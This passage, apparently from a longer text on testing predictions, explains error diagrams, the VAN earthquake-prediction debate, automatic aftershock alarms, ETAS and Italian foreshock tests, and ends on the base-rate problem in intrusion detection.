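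If τ is measured by area, n + τ can fall below 1 without any predictive skill. Suppose two regions have equal area, but one has 90% of the earthquakes. A permanent alarm in the active region covers half of the total area and misses only 10% of the earthquakes, so n + τ = 0.6, even though choosing that region requires only a map of past earthquakes. Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, proves that uninformative alarms all fall on the diagonal n + τ = 1 only if each region is weighted by its rate of earthquakes. The active region then has a weight of 90%, so the permanent alarm has τ = 0.9 and the sum is 1 again.

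In *Testing earthquake prediction methods*, Kossobokov (2005) explains the same weighting with a roulette wheel that has one sector for each past earthquake. A forecaster puts a chip on every sector whose earthquake lies inside the alarm area, and then nature spins the wheel. An alarm in a region with many past earthquakes requires many chips, while one on a quiet plain may require none.

The diagram also connects with costs. Suppose each missed earthquake costs a, keeping an alarm on costs b per day, and earthquakes occur at an average rate of λ (lambda) per day. The average daily loss is then

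a × λ × n + b × τ.

The best strategy is to raise an alarm whenever the current rate of earthquakes, given everything known that day, is at least b/a. This is the cost-loss rule with a daily rate in place of a probability. Molchan and Kagan (1992) showed in *Earthquake Prediction and its Optimization* that when the loss depends only on n and τ, a seismologist can work out the achievable combinations and let officials choose one. If the loss also depends on the number of separate alarms, these two tasks are harder to separate.

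Seismologists still use the diagram. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting*, a 2025 review, describes a score based on the area above a model's curve, where random guessing scores 0.5.

### Seven earthquakes

Kagan took the group's list of predictions for 1987 to 1989 and used the rules that Varotsos and colleagues had proposed for the 1996 debate. He dropped one alarm because its time limit was only "of the order of 1 month". That left 28. An earthquake counted as predicted if

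- its magnitude was at least 5 and within 0.7 of the predicted value,
- it was within 100 km of the predicted place, and
- it came within 11 days of the alarm, or 22 days if the alarm rested on a series of signals.

The Greek catalogue has 46 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more for the period, 36 of them within 100 km of a place VAN had named. Seven met all the conditions. The last column of the table shows, for each earthquake, whether an earlier one in the table would already have set off an alarm covering it, using the alarm windows Kagan used later in his paper.

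| VAN alarm | Earthquake | Magnitude | Days after alarm | Distance (km) | Covered by an alarm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Feb 1987 | 27 Feb | 5.9 | 2.0 | 48 | – |
| 15 May 1988 | 18 May | 5.8 | 3.2 | 48 | – |
| 15 May 1988 | 22 May | 5.5 | 7.3 | 49 | 18 May |
| 30 May 1988 | 2 June | 5.0 | 3.4 | 37 | 18 May |
| 30 May 1988 | 6 June | 5.0 | 7.3 | 43 | 18 May |
| 1 Sept 1988 | 22 Sept | 5.5 | 21.5 | 10 | – |
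| 30 Sept 1988 | 16 Oct | 6.0 | 16.5 | 7 | 22 Sept |

Five alarms matched all seven earthquakes, so the other 23 were false. The match of 22 September came half a day before the 22-day limit, and the earthquake of 16 October exceeded its predicted magnitude by 0.7, the most the rules allowed.

Estimating how many matches luck would produce by averaging over the whole country can give a wrong answer that is unfair to the forecaster. Kagan gives an example in which five alarms, each lasting a tenth of the period, all succeed in five separate regions. Four regions have one earthquake each and the fifth has 21. Chance would give 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 hits on average, so five hits look unremarkable, with a probability of 11%. But the probability of catching the only earthquake in each of four regions is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

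He therefore kept each earthquake's location and magnitude and shuffled only the times. He did this a million times, each time counting the earthquakes that matched the VAN alarms. The average was 3.26, and seven or more matched in 3.6% of the runs. Dividing 3.26 by the 36 earthquakes within reach gives an alarm share of 9%, already weighted by where earthquakes happen. VAN missed 29 of the 36, or 81%. The sum n + τ is 0.90, which puts VAN somewhat below the diagonal.

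A probability of 3.6% is below the usual 5% threshold, so VAN formally passed. It didn't pass with the US Geological Survey's earthquake catalogue for the same region. That catalogue gave six matches, and the probability of doing as well by chance was 11.6%, or 9.9% with simulations based on the years 1965 to 1993.

### An alarm after every shock

Kagan then tried a rule with no electrodes. He declared an alarm after each of the 46 earthquakes in the Greek catalogue, and let its size grow with the magnitude M of the earthquake that set it off:

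radius in km = Rc × 10^((1.2M − 4)/3)

duration in days = (10/3) × 10^(2(M − 4 − Tc)/3).

The formulas are variants of ones that seismologists use to identify aftershocks. Rc and Tc are adjustable, and Kagan set Rc to 6.25 km and Tc to 0 after what he calls "brief experimentation". With these values, a magnitude 5 earthquake triggers an alarm of about 15 days within 29 km, and a magnitude 6 earthquake triggers one of about 72 days within 73 km.

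| | VAN | Automatic alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 28 | 46 |
| Earthquakes predicted | 7 | 7 |
| Average in shuffled catalogues | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Chance of doing as well | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Adjustable numbers | 6 | 2 |
| Electrical measurements | Yes | None |

VAN and the automatic alarm each predicted 7 of the 46 earthquakes and missed the other 85%. The alarm share, again weighted by where earthquakes happen, was 3.26/46 = 7.1% for VAN and 2.20/46 = 4.8% for the automatic alarm. The automatic alarm is therefore level with VAN on the error diagram and to its left, because it missed the same share of earthquakes with a smaller alarm share. Its result was also more convincing than VAN's by the usual standard of significance, although it would not be considered a discovery.

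At least four of the seven earthquakes counted as VAN successes would also have fallen under alarms based only on a list of recent earthquakes, without any electrical signals. The magnitude 5.8 earthquake of 18 May 1988 puts the area within about 60 km under alarm for 53 days, which covers the earthquakes of 22 May, 2 June and 6 June. VAN issued its alarm of 30 May 12 days after the 18 May earthquake and named a place about 50 km from it. Similarly, the earthquake of 16 October came 24 days after one of magnitude 5.5, about 16 km away. The other three successes are harder to explain this way and are the best evidence for VAN.

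### Was the comparison fair?

Kagan chose Rc and Tc after looking at the data so that the rule would score seven, so the tie itself proves nothing. The small amount of alarm the rule needed to reach seven is informative, but it makes the rule look too good, since a different Rc or Tc might have done worse. For the same reason, the 0.4% is too low as a measure of luck.

VAN had the same problem on a larger scale. The six numbers Kagan counted are the minimum magnitudes for alarms and for earthquakes, the tolerance in magnitude, the two time limits and the radius. He argued that the VAN group had chosen them after seeing the results. Testing also involved less visible choices, such as which catalogue to use and where to draw the region's boundaries. He wrote that this should, in principle, disqualify any statistical test of VAN. His count of two for his own automatic alarm is slightly too low,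 because the alarm also depends on the magnitude cutoff of 5 and on the exponents in the formulas. But he took the cutoff from the VAN group's proposals and adapted the formulas from earlier work on aftershocks, so he had less freedom to fit the alarm to the results.

The automatic alarm also went off more often, 46 times against 28. (VAN's total rises to 43 if each alternative place counts as a separate alarm.) Most of the automatic alarms were much smaller, however. A VAN alarm covered a circle of 100 km radius for at least 11 days, about eight times as much space and time as the automatic alarm after a magnitude 5 earthquake. The automatic alarm is less of a burden if the main problem is keeping people out of buildings, because that depends on the area and number of days covered. The number of alarms matters more if each announcement causes its own disruption. To address this, Philip Stark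 proposed the semi-automatic alarm the same year.

Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996), in *Reply to "VAN earthquake predictions"*, rejected most of this. They wrote that Kagan had left out a number of successful predictions and used an arbitrary magnitude cutoff. They also wrote that VAN's success remained significant with aftershocks removed, if one used the rules the group had suggested since 1986 and counted all of its successes with main shocks. The complaint about the cutoff is odd, given where Kagan says he got it. The complaint about omitted successes is more serious, but it again depends on what counts as a success.

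Their best argument was that the number of successes is not a safe way to compare the two methods, because Kagan's rule predicts almost nothing but aftershocks, whereas most of the earthquakes that VAN predicted were main shocks. If so, the methods differ in usefulness even though they tied at seven. People in a damaged town already expect aftershocks, so a warning before the first big earthquake would be far more useful.

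This objection calls for a different score, but the automatic alarm is still a relevant baseline. One could give main shocks more weight, or count only main shocks, and then test both methods again. The automatic alarm would do poorly on such a test because it can catch a main shock only when a foreshock came first, and VAN might outperform it.

### Taking the aftershocks out

Seismologists also dealt with clustering by deleting the aftershocks from the catalogue, which they call declustering, and testing the predictions on the remaining earthquakes. If those earthquakes are independent, random alarms are a reasonable baseline and an automatic one is unnecessary.

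Deciding which earthquakes and alarms to delete is difficult. Kagan drew a window around each earthquake with the formulas above, using a smaller radius (Rc = 2.5 km), and removed every earthquake that fell inside the window of another. He also removed nine of the 28 VAN alarms because they came within 11 days of the one before. With short windows (Tc = 1), VAN had six successes against 2.5 expected by chance, and the probability of doing this well by chance was 3.3%. With longer windows (Tc = 0), it had three successes against 2.1 expected, and the probability was 35%. Changing one setting made a significant result insignificant, and there was no standard procedure for choosing the setting.

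The longer windows also removed the earthquake of 16 October 1988, the strongest of the seven, because the weaker one of 22 September had come first. The VAN group had some reason to complain that these windows were removing main shocks they had predicted.

Aceves, Park and Strauss (1996), in *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog*, were more favourable to VAN. They compared its predictions with random ones whose places and magnitudes followed the pattern of Greek earthquakes from 1960 to 1985. With a time limit of 22 days, 67.9% of VAN's predictions came true, compared with an average of 37.2% of the random ones, and fewer than 0.06% of the random runs did as well as VAN. After they removed aftershocks, VAN's success rate was 66.7%, which was still clearly significant. With another definition of aftershocks, it fell to 48.0%, a rate that random predictions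 would match up to 8% of the time.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Kagan's. Nineteen successes out of 28 alarms would give the rate of 67.9%, but Kagan counted only five. By the cost-loss rule, the higher rate makes responding to an alarm worthwhile if the response costs less than 68% of the loss it would prevent. Kagan's count lowers that limit to 18%. As with Finley's districts, the limits for a single town would be lower.

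Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996), in *Reply to "Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method"*, called the calculation "pioneering" and noted that VAN was also ahead of the baseline at a limit of five days, with a rate of 35.7%. But the baseline was still a form of random alarm, which used the map of past earthquakes without accounting for how recently they had occurred. The result is therefore evidence that VAN did better than random alarms based on that map, but it doesn't show whether VAN would have done better than an alarm after each earthquake.

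Declustering later weakened the results of a daily forecast that Kagan and Jackson published for the western Pacific, too. Kossobokov, who worked on a rival method, scored the forecast for April 2002 to September 2004. It was much better than random guessing on all 218 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more, but no better than guessing on the 151 that remained after he removed 67 aftershocks. Kossobokov suggested that simply keeping an alarm on wherever an aftershock was due, which is an automatic alarm, might work about as well as the forecast.

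### Alarms that follow earthquakes

Mulargia and Gasperini had meanwhile found something that would explain why VAN and the automatic alarm looked so similar. They first tested whether earthquakes followed VAN predictions more often than expected by chance. They tried 80 combinations of tolerances, magnitudes and regions, and the probability of doing as well by luck was at least 17% in all of them. In an earlier study, they had made 24 predictions at random times, each for a magnitude 5 earthquake at the average position of Greek earthquakes since 1900, and these did better than VAN's predictions.

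Then they reversed the test and looked for earthquakes before each prediction. Within 30 km and 11 days, 9 of the 29 predictions had a matching earthquake before them, and only 1 had one after. With a 22-day window, the figures were 12 and 4. They concluded that VAN predictions followed earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more, with nearly the same location and magnitude, too often for this to be luck.

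They overstated this. Only 2 of their 80 backward tests gave a probability below 5%, which is few for that many tests, even though the tests overlap. They also wrote that the backward match was much better "in all cases", but with the loosest limits, 120 km and 22 days, 26 predictions followed an earthquake and 28 preceded one.

Their forward tests also have a weakness. Many of them gave a probability of 99.9% or more, meaning that VAN did far worse than random guessing should. Riedel (2018), in *Statistical Tests for Evaluating Earthquake Prediction Methods*, a paper written for the 1996 debate, thought this was probably because the catalogue contained many aftershocks, which VAN was not trying to predict. The test treated all earthquakes as independent and so counted the aftershocks as failures. *Reply to "The VAN earthquake predictions"*, from the VAN side, adds that two other participants,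 Rhoades and Evison, had found a technical flaw in the procedure. The clustering of earthquakes therefore biased these tests against VAN, although it probably biased some others in VAN's favour.

Still, the backward pattern fits the table of seven earthquakes, where the alarms of 30 May and 30 September 1988 each came within two weeks of a strong earthquake in the same area. If VAN alarms did tend to follow earthquakes, they would catch aftershocks for the same reason the automatic alarm does. This could have happened without anyone cheating. Kagan noted that the group had no fixed procedure for reading the signals, so they may have interpreted them differently when the ground had recently been shaking. He also allowed that the signals might be real and appear both before strong earthquakes and during aftershock sequences, though he thought the connection would then be weak.

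Statistical significance would not have shown that the predictions were useful. Riedel observed that with enough predictions, a method only slightly better than chance will pass any significance test. He expected many prediction schemes to be "economically useless, but statistically significant" once the cost of false alarms was counted.

Kagan and Jackson (1996), in *Statistical Tests of VAN Earthquake Predictions*, concluded that seismologists needed a general strategy for evaluating predictions, and the VAN group agreed. Kagan proposed that a group first adjust its method on past data for as long as it liked, then fix every parameter and score the method on new earthquakes. He wrote in 1996 that no one had yet done this for VAN, although the method had been known since 1981. Jackson and Kagan (1998) restated the case against the method in *VAN method lacks validity* because "the myth persists".

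## Automatic alarms as the test for earthquake prediction, 1996 to 2026

When Kagan shuffled the times of Greek earthquakes, he left the VAN alarms unchanged. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 1996 and 1997 that such tests are misleading. Forecasters usually look at recent earthquakes before they predict the next one. If the earthquakes had come at other times, the forecasters would have made other predictions, so it makes little sense to hold the predictions fixed while shuffling the earthquake times.

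### Fixed predictions and shuffled earthquakes

In a hypothetical example, a town has two earthquakes in 1,000 days, on consecutive days. A forecaster who felt the first raises an alarm for the next day. A tester keeps this alarm fixed and redraws the dates of both earthquakes at random. An earthquake falls on the day of the alarm in about 0.2% of the draws, so the prediction appears to have had only a 1-in-500 chance of succeeding by luck. But in nearly all the draws, there is no earthquake on the day before the alarm, so the forecaster would not have raised it.

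A tester who holds predictions fixed treats the alarms as unrelated to the earthquakes. Luen and Stark, who restated the argument in 2008, compare this error to a famous mistake about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. People get the odds wrong if they treat the host's choice as unrelated to the position of the prize.

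Seismologists simulate earthquakes in several ways. Some spread them evenly at a constant rate, some give each district its historical rate, and some, like Kagan, keep the real places and magnitudes but shuffle the times. All of these methods break up the clusters, and some well-known claims of successful prediction rest on them. In the 1980s, Wyss and Burford used a lull in small earthquakes to predict one of magnitude 4.6 near Stone Canyon, California, about a year ahead. They put the probability of succeeding by luck at under 5%, but their calculation assumed that earthquakes were independent and occurred at a steady rate. Kossobokov and colleagues reported in 1999 that they had predicted four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997, with a probability of under 1% by luck. They accounted for where past earthquakes had occurred but not for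 clustering in time. Clustering may matter less for five-year alarms like theirs, but their figure does not measure its effect.

Removing the aftershocks first doesn't make shuffling safe. In the thesis *Earthquake prediction*, Luen found that the tests usually used to claim that the remaining earthquakes are independent were too weak to detect the clustering that was left, while better tests detected it. Shuffling tests also swap the times of the remaining earthquakes freely between places, and Luen found evidence that this is not valid.

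### An alarm after every strong earthquake on Earth

To show that the usual test is easy to pass, Luen and Stark built a forecaster with no practical value. After every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more anywhere in the world, it predicts another within 50 km and 21 days. They ran it on a global catalogue for 2000 to 2004, which has 2,013 such earthquakes, each of which triggered an alarm.

The rule predicted 320 earthquakes, but many of them were ordinary aftershocks. Luen and Stark therefore excluded any earthquake that followed a larger one within 50 km and 21 days, which left 85. They then held the alarms fixed and shuffled the earthquake times 1,000 times, applying the same exclusion each time. The alarms predicted at most 48 earthquakes in any shuffle.

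| Period | Smallest magnitude | Alarms | Earthquakes predicted | Stricter count | Highest stricter count in 1,000 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5.5 | 445 | 95 | 30 | 28 |
| 2004 | 5.8 | 207 | 24 | 7 | 10 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.5 | 2,013 | 320 | 85 | 48 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.8 | 996 | 114 | 29 | 19 |

The rule passes the standard test at the usual 5% level in every row. Even in the weakest row, only 4.1% of the shuffles did as well. But on the stricter count, it predicted 4% of the earthquakes in the full catalogue and raised about 24 alarms for each one. A new detector could produce the same statistically significant result and still provide no information beyond a list of recent earthquakes.

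The rule has some predictive value, because a moderate earthquake makes a larger one nearby more likely for a while. The shuffled catalogues lack this pattern, which makes the rule look very good in comparison. Reapplying the rule to each shuffled catalogue would probably not fix the test, because those catalogues contain hardly any clusters. A fix would require simulated earthquakes that cluster like real ones and a prediction method exact enough to run on them. The VAN group had no fixed procedure for reading its signals, so nobody could have worked out what it would have predicted for a different earthquake history.

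### Tossing a coin after each trigger

Stark instead proposes keeping the real earthquakes and varying the predictions. The tester counts how many earthquakes the forecaster's alarms caught and compares that result with how a simple rule would have done on the same record.

The semi-automatic alarm matches the forecaster's number of alarms on average. If the forecaster raised A alarms and there were N triggers, the tester keeps each trigger with probability A/N by tossing a weighted coin. The tester repeats the tosses many times and counts how often the semi-automatic alarm catches at least as many earthquakes as the forecaster did.

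In the online service example with 100,000 sessions, the keyword rule thinned to 300 alarms, the same number as the detector, catches 4.8 harmful sessions on average, compared with the detector's 14. The thinned rule catches between 2 and 8 in about 95% of runs, and 14 or more in only about three runs in a million. The tester can calculate these figures without a theory of when users do harmful things, because the only source of chance is the coin used to thin the rule's alarms, and its odds are known exactly.

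The comparison with VAN depends heavily on what the tester chooses to match. Randomly thinning Kagan's rule from 46 alarms to VAN's 28 would leave it with at least 4.3 of its seven successes on average, so VAN would come out ahead. Matching the alarm volume instead would favour Kagan's rule, because its alarms were mostly far smaller. When a forecaster raises more alarms than there are triggers, random thinning can't match the number of alarms, and the tester has to choose a more common trigger, such as earthquakes of a lower magnitude.

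Comparing forecasts with randomly varied predictions is not enough if the rule that generates those predictions is too simple. In 2001, Shi, Liu and Zhang made this kind of comparison for China's official annual forecasts from 1990 to 1998. The researchers divided the country into 3,743 small areas, treated each area in each year as one case, and used Peirce's score, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. They removed aftershocks from the catalogue, and their random forecasts used no information beyond the map of past earthquakes. Luen and Stark call random predictions that ignore clustering a straw man.

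Keeping the earthquakes fixed also limits the result to one history. A forecaster who beats the coin on seven earthquakes may lose to it on the next seven. Stark's side would answer that the alternative is to trust a model of large earthquakes, and too few large earthquakes have occurred to tell one model from another.

### ETAS and an alarm with one parameter

Many seismologists do trust a model, at least for the way earthquakes cluster. The best known is ETAS, short for "epidemic-type aftershock sequence", which Ogata developed in the 1980s. Every earthquake in this model can set off others, which can set off more, somewhat like infections. *Nonstationary ETAS models for nonstandard earthquakes* (2014) describes it through the expected rate of earthquakes at time t, given everything that has happened so far. The usual formula is

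λ(t) = μ + Σ K × e^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) ÷ (t − tᵢ + c)^p.

The sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, with magnitudes Mᵢ and times tᵢ, and M₀ is the smallest magnitude considered. A seismologist has to estimate five numbers:

- μ (mu), the background rate of earthquakes that no earlier one set off
- K, which sets the number of aftershocks in general
- α (alpha), which sets how fast that number grows with magnitude
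- c and p, which determine how quickly the aftershocks die away.

The ETAS alarm is on whenever λ(t) is above a threshold. If earthquakes really followed ETAS, no other alarm based on the catalogue could do better. Luen compared this alarm with a magnitude-dependent automatic alarm, which starts after an earthquake and lasts longer the larger the earthquake was. The automatic alarm has one parameter, while ETAS has five. Even when the earthquakes did follow ETAS, the model did not predict their timing much better than the simple rule did. On a real catalogue from southern California, ETAS again had only a slight advantage.

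The formula suggests why. After a single strong earthquake in a quiet area, the background rate hardly matters, and λ(t) stays above a threshold u for

(K/u)^(1/p) × e^(α(M − M₀)/p) − c.

The ETAS alarm is an automatic alarm whose length grows with magnitude. If α is 2 and p is 1.1, each extra unit of magnitude makes the alarm about six times longer. Kagan's alarms in Greece also grew with magnitude, by a factor of 4.6 per unit. ETAS can do better when many moderate shocks come close together, because it adds up their effects, but that may not happen often enough to change the score much.

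*Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity* supports the same conclusion. It compares three ways of forecasting simulated ETAS earthquakes. One adds up only the direct effects of past earthquakes, and the other two use the mean or median of many simulated futures, including aftershocks of aftershocks. All three did equally well for any given amount of alarm time. Alarms covering 1% of the time caught 21% of the large earthquakes, but catching more soon required much more alarm time. Many of the large earthquakes had no connection with earlier ones, so even perfect knowledge of the model doesn't help predict them.

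ETAS is also harder to use. Luen found that its parameters are difficult to estimate and that the estimates often describe a process that is not stable over time. Because the gain is so small, someone who only needs to know when to raise an alarm could reasonably choose the simpler rule.

### Betting against a reference model

A trivial rule may still seem too weak a baseline. A new detector should beat the best existing forecast, just as a new drug should be compared with the best existing treatment. *Basic models of seismicity* calls ETAS the standard model for testing hypotheses about earthquake activity. According to *Global Models for Short-Term Earthquake Forecasting and Predictive Skill Assessment*, the prediction platform RichterX uses an ETAS model as its reference, and anyone can review that model's performance on new earthquakes.

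Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, used the error diagram but measured the size of an alarm by the share of earthquakes that a reference model assigns to it. Their area skill score is the area above the resulting curve. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0.5 on average for one that adds nothing to the reference model.

A ten-year experiment on Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more compared two forecasts with a smoothed map of past earthquakes. One forecast came from pattern informatics, a method that looks for changes in earthquake activity. The other came from the US Geological Survey's national hazard map, which includes detailed information about faults. Neither did significantly better than the smoothed map, a much simpler model.

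A permanent alarm in the most active places has also served as a baseline in tests of M8, the method with five-year alarms. Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008), in *Earthquake Prediction*, note that these tests contain few earthquakes. For magnitude 8, one miss changes the share of missed earthquakes by about ten percentage points.

Another approach treats predictions as bets. In *Risk and return*, Zechar and Zhuang (2010) used it to judge Reverse Tracing of Precursors (RTP), which became famous in 2003 after its developers announced two successes. RTP looks for chains of earthquakes close together in space and time, then checks the surrounding area for eight kinds of warning pattern, with 64 thresholds in all. An alarm usually lasts nine months.

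In the gambling score, the forecaster stakes one credit on each alarm. A failure loses the credit, and a success wins (1 − p)/p credits, where p is the reference model's probability that the alarm will come true. A success earns 1 credit when p is 50% and 49 credits when p is 2%. If the model's probabilities are right, the forecaster breaks even on average. The score suits alarms of very different sizes because a success in a huge, active area earns little.

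RTP raised 29 alarms, and at most six of them came true:

| Alarm | Probability under reference model | Credits won | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2003 | 29.1% | 2.4 | No magnitude range or duration |
| California, 2003 | 2.3% | 43.1 | No time window |
| Italy, 2004 | 17.6% | 4.7 | Too weak on the magnitude scale announced |
| Japan, 2005 | 2.6% | 37.4 | Announced after the earthquake |
| Japan, 2006 | 16.2% | 5.2 | None |
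| North Pacific, 2007 | 6.4% | 14.7 | None |

If all six count, RTP gains 107.4 credits and loses 23, for a total of +84.4. Fewer than 0.009% of a million simulated gamblers who bet according to the reference probabilities did better. On a strict reading, only the last two count. In that case, Zechar and Zhuang leave out three of the doubtful alarms and treat the Italian one as a failure. The total drops to −4.15, and about 94% of the simulated gamblers did better. The result depends on four badly documented alarms, two of which account for most of the winnings.

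Zechar and Zhuang also did not penalise RTP in their score for seven large earthquakes outside its alarms, because RTP never forecast that an area was safe. They considered this the fairest reading, but a method that makes no forecast for most places can't lose credits there.

For the automatic alarm, the bigger problem is the reference model. Zechar and Zhuang took p from the long-run rate of earthquakes in each area, while acknowledging that earthquakes don't really come at a steady rate. If the true probability of success is q, the average profit per alarm is

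q × (1 − p)/p − (1 − q) = q/p − 1.

Suppose the long-run probability for some area and period is 2%, but a recent earthquake has raised it to 6%. Someone who raises an alarm after the earthquake then gains 2 credits per alarm on average, without any new method. If the odds came from an accurate clustering model, the same alarm would gain nothing on average. So a positive gambling score is convincing only if the odds already take recent earthquakes into account.

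Zechar and Zhuang suggested sending RTP to the testing centres of the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). Forecasters submit their code, and the centres run it automatically on new earthquakes. The measures of success are fixed in advance, and no one may change the code or its parameters during an experiment. Jackson had called for fully specified hypotheses and no adjustments in 1996, in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*. Testing RTP this way would have settled the argument over its first alarms, because the code would have had to specify a time window.

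The centres' tools, however, suit models that give probabilities. Biondini and Gasperini (2023), in *Comparison between alarm-based and probability-based earthquake forecasting methods*, note that CSEP's standard software did not yet include the tests for alarms. A threshold is enough to turn a probability into an alarm, but the reverse is harder, so the simplest rules were left out.

Comparing a detector with ETAS is a stronger test than comparing it with chance or with a map. But to use ETAS, someone has to choose a catalogue and estimate at least five parameters, and if they do it badly, ETAS becomes easy to beat. An automatic alarm leaves less to choose, and a sceptical reader can check it with a list of earthquakes and a calendar. Since Luen found that the two perform so similarly, it is reasonable to ask for both comparisons and to be suspicious of a detector that beats only one.

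This applies equally to neural networks that forecast earthquakes. A network trained on an earthquake catalogue uses the same information as ETAS and the automatic alarm. It can easily learn that earthquakes follow earthquakes, which would improve its score against random alarms. Only a gain over ETAS would suggest that it had found a pattern missing from the ETAS formula.

### Foreshock alarms in Italy

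FORE, an automatic alarm rule developed by a group in Bologna, is a serious competitor to earthquake prediction methods. It treats every moderately strong earthquake as a possible foreshock and raises an alarm for the area around it. An early version covered the area within 30 km of each earthquake of magnitude 4.4 to 4.8. Between 1960 and 2020, about 60% of Italian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more came within three months after such a shock, although the alarms covered less than 1% of space and time.

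Biondini and Gasperini compared a version of FORE with ETAS and with EEPAS, a model that treats every earthquake as a possible precursor of larger ones. They chose the settings on data from 1990 to 2011 and tested all three on the 27 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more from 2012 to 2021. Using separate periods avoids the hindsight in Kagan's test. However, they already had the later data, and they called for a test on future earthquakes. With alarm volume weighted by past earthquake rates, the area skill score was 0.90 for ETAS, 0.89 for FORE and 0.63 for EEPAS. The difference between ETAS and FORE was well within the margin of error.

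EEPAS did badly partly because the task didn't suit it. In earlier tests it had outperformed ETAS over longer periods. A user who needed alarms like these would still have been better off with the simple rule.

In *Pseudo-prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy based on temporal variation* (2025), Biondini, D'Orazio and colleagues then tested a new detector, BVAL. It uses the b-value, which describes how common small earthquakes are relative to large ones. A low b-value may indicate high stress in the rock. BVAL raises an alarm when the b-value of the last 150 earthquakes in an area falls below 0.9. FORE, the baseline, raises an alarm after each earthquake of magnitude 4.2 to 4.8. The researchers tuned on data from 1990 to 2004 and tested on 34 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more from 2005 to 2022.

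| Method | Length of each alarm | Earthquakes caught (of 34) | Weighted alarm volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVAL | 1 day | 17 | 0.09% |
| FORE | 1 day | 16 | 0.03% |
| BVAL | 3 months | 22 | 4.45% |
| FORE | 3 months | 25 | 1.58% |
| BVAL | 1 year | 23 | 12.7% |
| FORE | 1 year | 27 | 5.5% |
| ETAS | 1 day | 33 | 33.9% |

With alarms of three months or a year, FORE predicted more earthquakes than BVAL with less than half the alarm volume. With one-day alarms, BVAL predicted one more earthquake than FORE but used three times the alarm volume. By itself, BVAL performed worse than FORE, which uses only the magnitude of the latest earthquake, though the b-value may still contain information that FORE lacks.

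The comparison with ETAS is less clear. ETAS had the highest overall area skill score, 0.95 against 0.92 for FORE, but it raised more than 1.6 million alarms in 18 years, compared with 782 for FORE. ETAS caught the fewest earthquakes of all the methods below about 2% alarm volume and the most above 5%. With ETAS as the reference model, FORE performed significantly better. The two scores disagree because ETAS catches nearly everything once alarms cover a third of the weighted space and time. The whole range beyond that point adds to its overall score, but that range is only a thin strip of the diagram with ETAS as reference.

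ETAS might have done better at low alarm volumes with a higher alarm threshold. Biondini and colleagues had it raise an alarm whenever the expected rate in a cell about 42 km wide exceeded one earthquake in 100,000 days, and varied only the length of the alarms. By Molchan's cost rule, that threshold suits a user for whom one missed earthquake is as bad as 100,000 days of alarm. A user who wanted few alarms would raise it. In the 2023 test, the threshold was 20 times higher, and ETAS and FORE performed about equally. The 2025 result therefore supports using FORE as a baseline more than preferring it to a well-tuned ETAS.

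### Do aftershocks count?

The VAN group had complained that automatic alarms predict almost nothing but aftershocks, which people already expect. Luen and Stark's figures support the first part of this complaint. Of the 320 earthquakes their rule predicted, 235 came soon after a larger one nearby. The remaining 85 may also include some aftershocks, because a large aftershock can follow a smaller one more than 21 days after the main shock. The Italian tests also count aftershocks as targets, and one cell contained the magnitude 6.2 Amatrice earthquake of August 2016 and two strong aftershocks from the following January.

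But aftershocks can also be dangerous. One of the two in January 2017 had a magnitude of 5.7, and buildings that survived the first earthquake may be too weak to survive another. People who already expect more shaking may still benefit from knowing how long to stay out of a damaged house. A forecaster also cannot promise to predict only main shocks, because they can be recognised only afterwards.

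This objection is weaker because the automatic alarm is a baseline, not a proposed warning service. It is useful as a baseline because it catches the earthquakes that are easy to predict. If most of a detector's hits are aftershocks, the automatic alarm will match them, and the detector's owner can't count them as evidence of skill. On the stricter count in the worldwide test, the automatic alarm caught only about 4% of the earthquakes, so a detector that can actually predict main shocks should beat it without much difficulty.

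## Computer security and anomaly detection, 1999 to 2026

Seismologists have few large earthquakes to test their methods on, while computer security teams have plenty of data, almost none of which shows an attack. A small office network can produce a million log records a day, and perhaps two people a day try to break into it. Intrusion detection systems scan these records and raise alarms. Some look for signatures (traces of known attacks) and others for anomalies (anything unusual for a given user or machine).

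### Two intrusions in a million records

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (first presented in 1999 and expanded in 2000), asked how accurate an intrusion detector must be before its alarms deserve attention. His example is a site with a couple of dozen users, 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so the base rate b is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002.

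Bayes' rule turns the probability of an alarm given an intrusion into the probability of an intrusion given an alarm, which is the precision. With recall R and false-alarm rate F,

precision = b × R ÷ (b × R + (1 − b) × F).

The top of the fraction is the share of all records that belong to an intrusion and raise an alarm. The bottom adds the harmless records that raise one. For a detector that misses nothing (R = 1) and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the precision is

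0.00002 ÷ (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) = 0.67.

So even a detector with perfect recall needs a false-alarm rate this low for two thirds of its alarms to be real. The next table gives the results for other values.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
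| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

Precision falls by only nine percentage points when recall drops by almost a third, but by 50 when the false-alarm rate rises tenfold. Even when a detector raises no alarm on 99.9% of harmless records, 98% of its alarms are false. People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy, judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is.

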